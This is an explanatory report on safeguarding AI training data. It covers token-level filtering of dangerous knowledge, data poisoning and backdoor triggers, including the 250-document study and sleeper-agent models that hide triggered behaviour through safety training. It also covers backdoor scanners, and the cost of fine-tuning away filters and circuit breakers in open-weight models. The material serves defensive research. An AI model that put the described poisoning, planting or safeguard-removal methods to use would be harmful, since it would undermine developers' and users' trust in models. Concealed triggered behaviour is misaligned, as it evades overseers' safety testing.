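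Rathi and Radford think that refusal is easy after token removal because the model only has to distinguish familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. This would also explain why their filtered models were worse than the unfiltered one at telling neurology from infectious disease, since both were unfamiliar. A developer who removes a whole field may therefore be unable to teach the model to answer harmless questions about that field and refuse only the dangerous ones.

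### Imperfect labels and the choice of threshold

Labelling individual tokens by hand would take far too long, so Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder. This tool breaks down a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which correspond to recognisable topics. They selected 600 medical features and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, so it covered all of "insert the catheter" and not just the last word.

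A small classifier trained on these labels reached an F1 of 0.89 on web text. The document classifier reached 0.94 but made a worse filter, which is another reason not to choose a filter by F1 alone. The two scores measure performance on different tasks, and a classifier can correctly identify a document as medical and still discard all the useful biology in it.

When Rathi and Radford flipped some of the labels at random, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective, although further errors did less additional damage. Training a token classifier on cruder labels, for whole sentences or documents, made the filter only slightly worse. Unlike document classifiers, token classifiers trained on a weaker model's labels could also improve on those labels, which is useful for subjects where nobody has good labels.

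A developer with a poor classifier can lower its threshold to remove more text. Rathi and Radford tried removing between 3% and 50% of all tokens. The most aggressive filters removed nearly all the medical text and much of the other text, and larger models could still learn other subjects from what remained. But these filters also made the models somewhat worse at everything.

A filter can wrongly flag some subjects more than others, just as it can with groups of writers. A weapons filter makes most of its mistakes on biology and chemistry. If those subjects make up 2% of the text, a filter that wrongly removes 1% of the training set could remove half of the material on them. A developer therefore has to train models at several thresholds and see where they start to get worse at subjects close to the filtered one. Doing this with full-sized models would be extremely expensive, so in practice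 developers have to choose a threshold using small models and hope that it also suits the large one. If it does not, they may find out only at the end of a long training run, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*.

The best threshold may also change as developers use more computing power. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) studies filters for low-quality text and finds that using no filter can be best. This suggests that developers lose useful training data when they discard harmless text to remove a little more weapons text, though it does not mean they should keep weapons text.

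### Where filtering works badly

Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering can durably remove knowledge of a whole field of science or engineering, but not of a niche topic. This is probably because a model can infer some of a narrow topic from the wider field. Language models can sometimes infer facts that no single training document states, much as image models combine harmless elements into a harmful picture. Results also seem to depend on the details, since Casper and colleagues cite a test in which filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model.

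Filtering is perhaps easiest for biological models, because databases record which organism a genetic sequence comes from. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms from its training data. Even for biological models, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* calls it an open question whether filtering becomes more effective as models grow.

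Filtering is much harder for cybersecurity. Finding a flaw to fix it takes nearly the same skills as finding one to exploit it, and Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit attackers without also limiting defenders. Anthropic handles the problem outside the training data. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the two are configurations of one model, and Fable, the version for general use, has extra safeguards that block certain biology and cybersecurity tasks.

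Rathi and Radford suggest that a company could instead offer the public a filtered model and give trusted users a complete one. It could make the complete model by continuing to train the filtered one on the missing text, rather than training both from scratch. They expect this further training to be affordable for a developer but still quite expensive for an attacker.

General behaviours such as toxicity are also poor targets. Toxic text mostly uses words that also appear in harmless text, so a model can learn to produce it from other sources. Removing toxic text may even be counterproductive. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* cites research arguing that models trained on some toxic text represent toxicity better internally, which makes the behaviour easier to remove later. Rathi and Radford's success with refusals is consistent with this, because medicine has a vocabulary and a body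 of facts that a filter can remove almost entirely.

A classifier trained mainly on English may miss instructions in Russian or Chinese that it would catch in English, and a model that learns them in one language may be able to explain them in another. Bengio and colleagues add that cultural biases affect what moderators consider harmful, and that the same passage can be harmful in one context but not in another. Rathi and Radford's results come from educational web pages in English, so they do not show how well token filtering would work on the multilingual text that commercial developers use.

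### The censorship objection

The same filtering that keeps a model from learning about nerve agents could keep it from learning about a massacre. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers who make AI safer are also building better tools for censors. They consider filtering the most fundamental of these tools. Jailbreaks can often get around a refusal, but a model can't reveal a fact it never learned unless the prompt supplies it.

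Their main example is China, where AI companies filter out politically "problematic" text and compile lists of forbidden keywords, according to a Financial Times report they cite. Some Western models also give censored answers when users write in Simplified Chinese, apparently because censorship has shaped the public text available in that language. This can happen without the models' developers intending it or knowing about it.

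Ball and Hackemann also discuss reasons to worry less. Filtering is the most expensive of these methods to misuse, since it requires access to the training process and training a new model from scratch. Censors also have easier options, such as changing a chatbot's hidden instructions or banning foreign models. But the cost argument is weak, because the most likely censors are governments and companies that are training models anyway, and filtering adds little to their costs. The easier options are not much reassurance either, since they are also easier to undo.

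Ball and Hackemann do not want safety research to stop. They call for independent audits, tests that reveal what information a model suppresses, and competition between models, so that no single developer decides what everyone can find out. Users can get around a filter by giving the model a document missing from its training data or letting it search the web, which helps someone who wants to build a weapon as much as someone who wants to read about a massacre.

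The best safeguard against abuse is probably for developers to disclose what they filter. They could publish their definition of harmful text, the share of text removed for each topic, and test results for models with and without the filter. Outsiders would then have a chance of noticing if a weapons filter had started removing political text. Developers should not publish a list of the removed documents, because that would help attackers, just as a list of LAION's deleted links would have.

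### What developers disclose

In 2026 the leading companies disclosed almost nothing about filtering dangerous knowledge from their training text. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has one sentence on filtering, and the only purpose it mentions is reducing personal information. OpenAI also credits changes in the composition of the pretraining data for part of the model's better behaviour, but its overview doesn't describe them. Its summary of training content for the EU mentions "safety filtering" and lists tools it may use against illegal material, including keyword rules, hashes and classifiers, but gives no thresholds or amounts. The EU form's question is specifically about illegal content, and a lot of text that could help someone make a weapon is legal.

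OpenAI has become less specific about what it filters out of its training data. In its card for GPT-4o, it listed chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material among the things it removed, and added that filtering alone could not deal with harms that depend on context. In its card for GPT-5.6, it referred to "harmful or sensitive content" and gave sexual content involving minors as an example.

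Other companies are just as brief. In June 2026 Anthropic described its methods for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 only as data cleaning and filtering, "including deduplication and classification". This leaves it unclear whether the company used the weapons filter it had tested the year before. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* mentions pornographic and violent content and child abuse material, but not weapons knowledge. Google DeepMind's later *Gemini 3.7 Flash* card refers readers to the previous model's card. These companies may well filter weapons text without mentioning it, but outsiders cannot tell.

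Disclosure matters most for open-weight models, whose users can switch off any separate safeguards. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published with the company's first open-weight model, is clearer than most about which filters were not used. Reflection AI removed duplicates, personal data and sexual or otherwise "not safe for work" content, but left filters for specific harms to future training. It nevertheless rated Beam's effect on the risk of biological and chemical weapons as limited, partly by comparing Beam with open-weight models already available to download. Such comparisons would be more informative if developers published how much text they had filtered. Casper and colleagues note that model cards often omit this, which makes it hard to work out why filtering succeeds in one model and fails in another.

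## Guarding training data against planted material

In data poisoning, an attacker plants material in a training set so that the model learns something its developer did not intend. This material may look harmless, so filters for inherently harmful content, such as abuse images and weapons text, may miss it. Developers are vulnerable because they train on web pages that anyone can write or edit. Poisoning changes the model's weights, whereas prompt injection works on a finished model while it is in use.

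Some poisoning makes a model worse in general or trains it to state something false. The most studied kind creates a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a backdoor as a learned conditional instruction to do what the attacker chose if the trigger appears. A trigger can be a word, a sentence, a writing style or a faint pattern in an image, according to the survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026). Without the trigger, the model behaves normally, so ordinary safety tests are unlikely to reveal the backdoor.

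### The 250-document study

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a large model, that would mean planting an unrealistic amount of text. In October 2025 a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published the largest test of this assumption, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens of text. They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in each training set to make the model write gibberish whenever its input contained the trigger.

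The researchers then had each model continue 300 pieces of text, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the results. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, so gibberish scores high. A rise of 50 meant the text was noticeably damaged. With 250 planted documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, while text written without the trigger stayed normal. With 100 documents, the attack failed at every size.

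The table shows how little of the training text the 250 documents made up for models trained on the standard 20 tokens per parameter.

| Model size (parameters) | Training text (tokens) | Planted share |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The largest model was trained on over 20 times more clean text than the smallest, but this did not weaken the attack. One possible reason is that larger models need fewer examples to learn something. Another is that clean text hardly ever contains the trigger, so it doesn't teach the model to respond to the trigger differently.

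Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, with a more harmful backdoor. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. The attack needed about the same number of planted examples whether they used 1,000 or 100,000 clean examples.

The study does not show that 250 documents would be enough for a much larger model. It is also unclear whether so few documents could plant more harmful behaviour during pretraining. Anthropic notes that earlier researchers found it harder to make models write insecure code or ignore their safety training than to make them produce gibberish. The pretrained models did not go through the usual fine-tuning, which might have weakened the backdoor. The researchers also put the documents into the training sets themselves, whereas Anthropic considers getting material into a developer's data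 to be an attacker's main difficulty.

### Why a percentage limit gives no protection

If a developer with ten trillion tokens of text accepts up to 0.001% bad data, that limit allows 100 million bad tokens, about 240 times as many as the 250 documents contained. If a fixed number of documents is enough, the limit offers no protection, and it allows more bad data as the dataset grows. Spot checks don't help much either. If reviewers read a million documents at random out of ten billion, they would have about a 2.5% chance of seeing even one of the 250.

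Percentage limits do make sense for protecting a model's general quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a share *ε* of the training tokens and measured the relative increase in perplexity on clean text, Δ. They found that it approximately followed

Δ ≈ *Cε*ᵃ,

where *C* and *a* depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. In this case the damage does grow with the share of bad data.

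The share of planted examples can also matter for more targeted attacks. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to have a hidden liking for a chosen subject and found that 2,000 planted examples out of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 out of 10,000. So the fixed-number rule is not universal, but a developer who doesn't know which attack to expect cannot rely on a percentage.

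### Recording sources and freezing copies

The earliest defence is to record where each document came from, when the developer collected it and who could have changed it. If a source later turns out to be poisoned, the developer can find everything that came from it.

Freezing a copy protects against later changes. This matters most for datasets such as LAION-5B that consist of links, because an attacker can buy an expired web address and put new content there. A developer can store the original files, or store their cryptographic hashes and reject any download that doesn't match. This mainly requires storage space. However, a frozen copy still contains anything an attacker planted before it was made. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the text in a copy of Wikipedia.

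Attackers can also plant text through reader comments, which let strangers add to pages they don't own. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a planted comment would end up in a training set. To avoid harming real websites, they inserted the comments into saved copies of web pages. They found comments on 3.4% of pages. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of the pages with those comments passed the filters. Multiplying the three rates gives an estimate that about 0.13% of all pages would carry a planted comment into the training set.

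That is a small fraction, but it's about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3, a large open training set. The estimate may be too high, because in a separate count only 23% of pages with comments let people post without an account. Advertisements turned out not to be a risk, because crawlers almost never save their text.

Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments or filtering them separately, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post, and comparing snapshots of a page to find newly added text. They did not test how well these measures work. Removing comments would affect few pages, but it would discard useful discussions. Website owners can help by requiring an account to post or limiting how fast people can post.

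### Removing duplicates and screening for outliers

Developers routinely remove duplicate documents to avoid wasting computing power. This should also remove copies of a planted document, but it had no effect on the planted comments in the study by Graf and colleagues. This is probably because the tool compared whole documents, and two different pages containing the same comment are not duplicates.

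Ordinary quality filters seem to remove more planted text, but they don't really detect it. They removed 94.5% of the pages with planted comments and 92.8% of the pages with natural comments, so they discard most web pages of this kind whether or not anyone has tampered with them.

Outlier screening looks for examples that differ from the rest, such as those with an oddly common word. It can work very well on crude attacks. Draganov and colleagues tested two screens on a standard backdoor dataset with a made-up trigger word. One compared word frequencies, and the other had a language model review the examples. Both caught every planted example. On clean data, they wrongly flagged 3.6% and 7.8% of examples respectively. As with Amazon's image scan, these error rates are tolerable if the developer just deletes whatever is flagged.

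Screening is much weaker when the planted examples look ordinary. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that most versions of three anomaly detectors found none of the planted examples that resembled normal, relevant training data. Some planted influence survived every kind of data screening that Draganov and colleagues tried, so developers also need to examine the finished model.

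### Rewriting samples with another model

A developer can have another language model rewrite every training example instead of deciding which ones are suspicious. Rewriting tends to remove odd strings, including many triggers, while keeping the meaning.

Halloran and Bhatt (2026), in *Be Kind, Rewrite*, tested this on fine-tuning data. For each training example, their system finds similar examples in a collection of safe text and gives them to the rewriting model as a guide. They compared the method with other defences on five backdoor attacks and four models of roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters. They measured attack success as the share of prompts containing the trigger that produced a harmful answer. They measured running time for one attack on one of the models.

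| Defence | Average attack success | Extra running time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.6% | None |
| Rewriting with safe examples | 30.7% | 39% |
| Rewriting without examples | 40.2% | 14% |
| CleanGen, which replaces suspicious words as the model writes | 49.0% | 619% |
| CROW, which changes the training method | 68.6% | 96% |
| Storing the weights less precisely | 71.5% | None |

Rewriting gave the best average protection with a moderate amount of computation, and it did not lower the models' average scores on seven general benchmarks. However, the trigger still worked almost a third of the time. CleanGen did slightly better on one model, but it made generating answers almost 100 times slower, and this slowdown would recur every time someone used the model. Rewriting takes more computation as the dataset grows, so these figures do not show that it would be practical for trillions of tokens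 of pretraining text.

Rewriting with safe examples also helped against poisoning without a trigger. When 2% of the fine-tuning examples were malicious, the larger Llama model's compliance with harmful requests rose from 2.1% to 72.0%. Rewriting the data this way first limited compliance to 33.4%, while simple paraphrasing did not help.

Graf and colleagues paraphrased web pages containing several kinds of planted text and checked what was left. Gibberish survived in 1.2% of documents, and a trigger attached to harmful answers survived in 6.7%. But false claims that one company or product was better than another survived in 65.3%, because a good paraphrase keeps the claims in the original. These results suggest that paraphrasing is a better defence against strange triggers than against propaganda.

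### Further training on clean data

If a model has already been trained on planted text, further training on clean data may weaken the effect. Souly and colleagues tried this with a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. More clean pretraining slowly made the trigger less reliable, at a rate that depended on how the planted text had been mixed into the earlier training. They had too few runs to explain why.

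Graf and colleagues measured how much fine-tuning reduces the effect of planted text. They planted text favouring one company over its rival, then fine-tuned the models on clean conversations. When planted text made up 0.1% of pretraining tokens, the smallest model, with 65 million parameters, favoured the chosen company 18.6 percentage points more often. Fine-tuning reduced this to 7.4 points. For the largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, it reduced the effect from 19.0 points to 2.6. Developers fine-tune their models anyway, so this defence requires almost nothing extra. It worked better on larger models, though even the largest was small by commercial standards.

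Deliberate backdoors can be harder to remove. Earlier, Anthropic researchers built "sleeper agents", models with backdoors that survived several kinds of safety training. One kind, training on inputs designed to provoke bad behaviour, made the backdoor harder to detect. The researchers added these backdoors after pretraining, so the result may not apply to text planted on the web. More specialised training has removed backdoors more successfully in some models, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

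Most of this research concerns what a chatbot writes. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) examines the more serious question of whether planted web text can make an AI agent take a harmful action even after its later training is complete.

### Scanning the finished model

A company that downloads an open-weight model usually can't inspect the training data, but it can examine the model itself. Finding an unknown trigger is difficult because there are an enormous number of possible phrases. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner developed at Microsoft that narrows the search by using what the model has memorised.

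Language models memorise some of their training text, and those with backdoors tend to memorise the planted examples especially well. The scanner gives the model only the formatting markers that normally come before a user's message, and the model often reproduces training examples, sometimes including the trigger. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings and collects strings that keep appearing.

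The scanner then places each candidate string in front of ordinary prompts and looks for three signs of a trigger: the model processes the string almost separately from the rest of the prompt, its output becomes less varied, and that output differs greatly from its output without the string. The scanner does not have to find the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to set off the backdoor.

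*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produced a fixed output, with no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also recovered working triggers from most of the six models that had learned to write insecure code. The scanner requires no retraining, which reduces the computation needed.

Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false positive rate. If the true rate were 20%, a test of thirteen would still produce no false alarms about 5% of the time. Backdoors are probably rare among public models, so even a low false positive rate could make most flags wrong.

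The scanner also needs access to the weights, so customers cannot use it on a model that stays on a company's servers. Microsoft warns that it works best when the trigger produces a fixed response and may miss other kinds of backdoor. The researchers assumed that the backdoor came from fine-tuning, and a model might not memorise a few hundred documents from a huge pretraining set nearly as well.

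Other methods can give an investigator a useful clue without finding the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on a model whose trigger contained the word "deployment". The top results included several phrases about deployment, but none set off the backdoor. Researchers have also trained simple classifiers on a model's internal activity to detect when it is about to misbehave. These were very accurate on some sleeper agents, but Halloran and Bhatt cite later work that found their accuracy depends heavily on how much of the training data was poisoned.

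In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested, under the same conditions, attacks and defences from before, during and after fine-tuning. They found that defences designed for one stage rarely worked against attacks from another. A developer who screens fine-tuning data, for example, still needs to check whether the base model already contains a backdoor.

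### Artists who alter their own images

Some artists use the idea behind poisoning to protect their work. Before publishing an image, they run it through a program that makes changes too subtle for people to notice but large enough to mislead a model that trains on it. Glaze makes it harder for a model to learn the artist's style. Nightshade makes the model associate the style with unrelated things. Artists and others had downloaded the two programs almost nine million times by mid-2025, according to the University of Cambridge.

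This protection has not lasted well. In June 2025, researchers from Cambridge, the Technical University of Darmstadt and the University of Texas at San Antonio announced LightShed, a tool that detects and removes these changes. It identified images protected by Nightshade with 99.98% accuracy, and the cleaned images could be used for training again. The researchers said they wanted to warn artists and encourage better tools.

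Artists are at a disadvantage because they have to choose their protection before developers respond to it. A developer can save the image until someone finds a way to remove the protection, and the artist cannot update copies that others have already collected. Developers have the same advantage against malicious poisoning, since they can inspect the data after the attacker has planted it. Detection could also help artists if developers treated protection as a request not to use the image and left it out of the training set, but nothing in the image can force them to.

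## Making safeguards last in models anyone can download

Developers who publish a model's weights have to build in all safeguards before release, and users then have unlimited time to remove them. Companies designed most of today's safeguards for models that stay on their own servers.

### Why ordinary safeguards come off

People who download a model can leave out its filters, and they can undo its refusal training because the knowledge is still in the weights. Jain and colleagues, quoted in *Deep Ignorance*, found that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" around abilities that stay intact. A little more fine-tuning can expose those abilities again.

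According to Casper and colleagues, people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, and modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child abuse material. A company can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident when it fine-tunes the model on its own harmless documents.

"Unlearning" methods try to remove knowledge from a finished model, but most have proved vulnerable to fine-tuning too. Their developers often report that a model withstood fine-tuning on thousands of examples. Casper and colleagues find that when other teams attack the same methods, the best withstand only several hundred steps. The few that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

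### Measuring tamper resistance

To measure tamper resistance, testers compare a protected model with an otherwise identical unprotected one. They fine-tune the protected model on text about the blocked subject and test it at intervals, stopping when it matches the unprotected model or when they have used up a fixed budget. The result is the amount of fine-tuning done, measured in steps, tokens or dollars.

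A step is one update of the weights, based on a batch of examples. Steps are easy to count but hard to compare, since one team's batch may hold 4 examples and another's 64. Tokens are a better measure of how much text the attacker needs. To get from tokens to money, testers can use a rule of thumb for the number of arithmetic operations in training:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

Dividing this by the speed of a chip gives the time the attack takes, and multiplying that time by the chip's rental price gives the cost. Finding or writing the text costs extra.

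All these numbers depend on how well the testers attack. A badly chosen learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, can make a weak safeguard look strong. Glarou and Jaggi therefore tried several settings against each model and reported the one that worked fastest. Attackers can also prune a model, merge it with another or alter its internal activity directly, but researchers have rarely tested defences against these methods. Developers seldom publish such tests. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported attacking it by fine-tuning before release.

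### How *Deep Ignorance* filtered its training text

If a model never learned something, an attacker cannot uncover it and has to teach it from scratch. Researchers from the nonprofit AI lab EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford tested whether this makes filtering training data harder to undo than other safeguards. They released their paper, *Deep Ignorance*, in August 2025 and presented it in 2026 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference.

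The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from ordinary web pages and the last 50 billion from a higher-quality mix with much more science. Because the biology knowledge they wanted to remove is related to weapons but harmless in itself, they could publish their models and most of their methods.

The researchers started with 24,453 scientific papers that experts had labelled as relevant to biological threats. A language model extracted technical terms from most of these papers, and the researchers kept 6,178 terms that were much less common in general biology papers. The filter passed a document immediately unless it contained at least two of the terms. About 91.6% of the web documents passed this way, with almost no computation. In a test, the list flagged 98% of the target documents, but only 44% of the documents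 it flagged were targets.

A classifier could then examine the flagged documents. The researchers trained it on about 198,000 examples, including papers that a language model had rewritten as lectures, exams and articles, so that it would recognise the subject outside scientific journals. They set its threshold at 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1. Running both stages on all the text used 0.83% as much computation as training the model. Having a language model write the classifier's examples accounted for about half of that.

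The researchers compared two filters. The strong filter removed every document the keyword list flagged, which was 8.4% of the web documents and 9.4% of those in the final mix. The weak filter did the same for the web documents, but in the final mix it used the classifier to keep flagged documents that were harmless, and removed only 5.0%.

### What the filtered models knew

The biology questions in WMDP, the test that Anthropic also used in its filtering experiment, are easy to game. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, against 25% for random guessing. Three other language models all answered 405 of the questions correctly from the answer options alone.

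The researchers therefore made two harder versions. One leaves out those 405 questions. The other hides the options from the model and checks which of the four answers the model gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question.

| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, all questions | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| Biology, guessable questions removed | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
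| Biology, options hidden | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing when the options were hidden. On the multiple-choice version without the guessable questions, they still scored 9 or 10 points above guessing, compared with 18 for the unfiltered model. So filtering removed all the measurable knowledge on one test and about half on the other. Some of the remaining half may be skill at eliminating wrong options.

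General ability hardly changed. The weak filter's higher average comes almost entirely from one reading comprehension test, so it is not good evidence that filtering improves a model. The researchers also checked whether the filtered models did badly only because they had seen fewer multiple-choice questions. After extra training on nearly 99,000 documents in that format, the filtered and unfiltered models each gained about two points, so the gap stayed the same.

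### The attack with 305 million tokens

The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the same 24,453 papers twice over, which took about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. In two runs they changed all the weights, and in two others they trained only adapters, small sets of extra weights added to the model. They knew of no earlier study that reported attacking this kind of safeguard with so many steps. The longest previous attack on their list used 3,000.

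The filtered models learned some of the missing biology but still scored below the unfiltered model at the end. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles instead did not raise their biology scores, so a company fine-tuning a filtered model on its own harmless documents would probably not undo the filtering.

EleutherAI's blog post on *Deep Ignorance* calls a model tamper-resistant if it still performs below the unfiltered model after the attack. The researchers avoid the term "tamper-robust" because they expect that enough good data would overcome any filter. Their attack did not last long enough to show how much data that would take.

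### Circuit breaking

For comparison, the researchers used circuit breaking, which earlier tests had found to be the most tamper-resistant method for finished models. It trains a model to scramble its internal activity when it processes a forbidden subject. The developer records the model's activity on harmful and harmless text, then trains adapters at several layers so that activity on harmful text points in an unrelated direction while activity on harmless text stays the same. In a stronger variant, the developer also disturbs the model's internal activity during training to draw out the unwanted knowledge, so that the model learns to withhold it even under attack.

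The two defences have almost opposite strengths.

| Test or attack | Filtering | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | Slightly worse | Slightly better |
| Questions with options hidden | Slightly better | Slightly worse |
| Sixteen solved examples in the prompt | Worse | Better |
| A string optimised to draw out answers | Better | Worse |
| Fine-tuning on biology papers | Holds up well | Fails quickly |
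| Fine-tuning on Wikipedia | Unaffected | Fails quickly |
| A passage containing the answer in the prompt | Fails | Holds |
| Fine-tuning and a passage together | Fails | Fails |

Filtering training data fails when the prompt contains a passage with the answer, because the model can still use information it is given. The researchers tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstract, but almost as well as the unfiltered model when the prompt included it. Circuit breaking works in these cases because it responds to the subject, wherever the information comes from.

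A model with both defences therefore resists more kinds of attack than a model with only one. It withstood attacks that used solved examples and helpful passages, and it resisted fine-tuning at least as well as a model with filtering alone. But no model withstood fine-tuning followed by questions with the abstract in the prompt. This is probably because fine-tuning disables the circuit breaker and the abstract then supplies the information that the filter had kept out.

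It is unclear how much this combined attack matters in practice. An attacker who can find the right passage could read it themselves, so the model may add little. But experts are better than novices at searching for and interpreting technical information, and the same may be true of models. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of whether a large model that lacks knowledge of a subject is worse at researching it.

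The same weakness can be useful when a model stays on a company's servers. The company could keep the dangerous knowledge in a separate database and connect the filtered model to it only for trusted users.

### A failed attempt to teach false facts

The researchers also tried to replace the missing knowledge with errors. Anthropic had earlier shown on a small scale that training on invented documents can change what a model believes. If a model had learned a wrong procedure, an attacker would have to correct that error as well as teach the right procedure.

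The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the biology papers in two ways. One version contained errors that a non-expert would not notice. The other changed the text radically and filled it with references to high-school cell biology. The researchers mixed these documents into the last stage of training.

Training the models on false documents slightly slowed fine-tuning attacks, as measured by multiple-choice questions. It did not help on the other tests, and it often raised the models' biology scores. The researchers suspect that even false documents made the models familiar with biological language, which helped them guess. Claude had also rewritten each paper separately, so the errors probably did not form a consistent false account.

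The researchers also tested how well filtering prevents a model from complying with harmful requests, which is a general behaviour rather than knowledge. They attacked a smaller model that another team had trained on data without toxic and harmful text. It resisted fine-tuning only slightly better than an unfiltered model did, and it was easier to manipulate with examples in the prompt.

### The protein models

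An October 2026 study, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, is less encouraging about how long the effects of filtering last. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and other organisations trained models on proteins instead of text. These models learn to fill in missing parts of a protein's sequence, which also helps them predict how mutations will affect the protein. Developers usually release such models openly, and someone might misuse them to design a more dangerous virus.

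The researchers trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Their broadest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, about 4.8% of the entries. The narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, about 0.11%.

Filtering had a larger effect on larger models. From the smallest model size to the largest, the unfiltered model's predictions of mutations in viral proteins improved by 0.196 on a correlation scale, compared with only 0.071 for a model trained without viral proteins. For other proteins, both improved by about 0.23. Filtering therefore prevented most of the improvement on viral proteins while barely affecting other proteins.

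Most of the effect, however, came from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, and the filter made almost no difference to predictions about the influenza family. A filter's average effect can therefore hide how little it does about a particular virus.

The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the excluded proteins until they matched the unfiltered ones. The table shows the most expensive task, filling in missing parts of viral proteins, for the broadest filter. The researchers published the cost for the largest model, and the other costs use the same conversion rate.

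| Parameters | Operations needed (billion billion) | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 35 million or fewer | Under 0.04 | Under $0.15 |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 | $1–1.50 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | $14–15 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 | $47–79 |

The cost is based on a rental price of $4 an hour for an H100, a chip widely used for training AI models. The attack takes 12 to 20 hours on one chip for a model with 3 billion parameters. Recovery made the models slightly worse at other proteins, but this loss was small compared with the ability regained.

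An attacker could undo part of the filter's effect even without viral data. Fine-tuning the largest filtered model on measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins closed 63% of its original gap with the unfiltered model on viral proteins. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training, so the filtered one remained behind.

The researchers trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, so chance may have affected some of the differences. They also trained for fewer steps than the developers of the original protein models did. The effect of filtering was still growing when they stopped, so longer training might have made the filters more effective. None of the tests measured whether a model could help someone cause harm.

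### State of the art and cheap to undo

The same researchers estimated that undoing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100. The four fine-tuning runs took about 17 hours on two H200 chips, so one run that changed all the weights would take roughly 10 chip-hours, which would cost about $50 at $5 an hour.

The rule of thumb for training gives a similar answer. Multiplying 6 by 6.9 billion parameters and 305 million tokens gives 12.6 billion billion operations, or about 10 hours on an H100 at the speed assumed for the protein models. This attack still left the filtered models below the unfiltered one. Complete recovery would take more computation, though probably not enough to change the conclusion.

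Filtering is still the state of the art because the alternatives are much weaker. At $50 for 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, a safeguard that fails after a few hundred steps costs a dollar or two to remove. Filtering raises this to $50 or more, which is a large relative improvement but still a trivial sum for anyone determined to build a weapon. *Deep Ignorance* likewise argues that someone with the equipment and skill to run 100 steps can almost certainly run several thousand.

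The estimate of under $100 assumes that the attacker already has suitable text and knows how to fine-tune a model. Getting that text may be the larger obstacle. Creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000, and *Deep Ignorance* suggests that collecting good training data for an attack could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require experts. As a precaution, its researchers did not publish the documents their filter had removed.

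Nobody knows how strong this obstacle is. The papers used in the attack came from PubMed, a public index of biomedical research, so experts had to select them but not write them. A real weapons dataset might be much harder to assemble, but an attacker might succeed with a smaller or less carefully chosen one. For the protein models, the obstacle barely exists, because most of the relevant sequences are in public databases.

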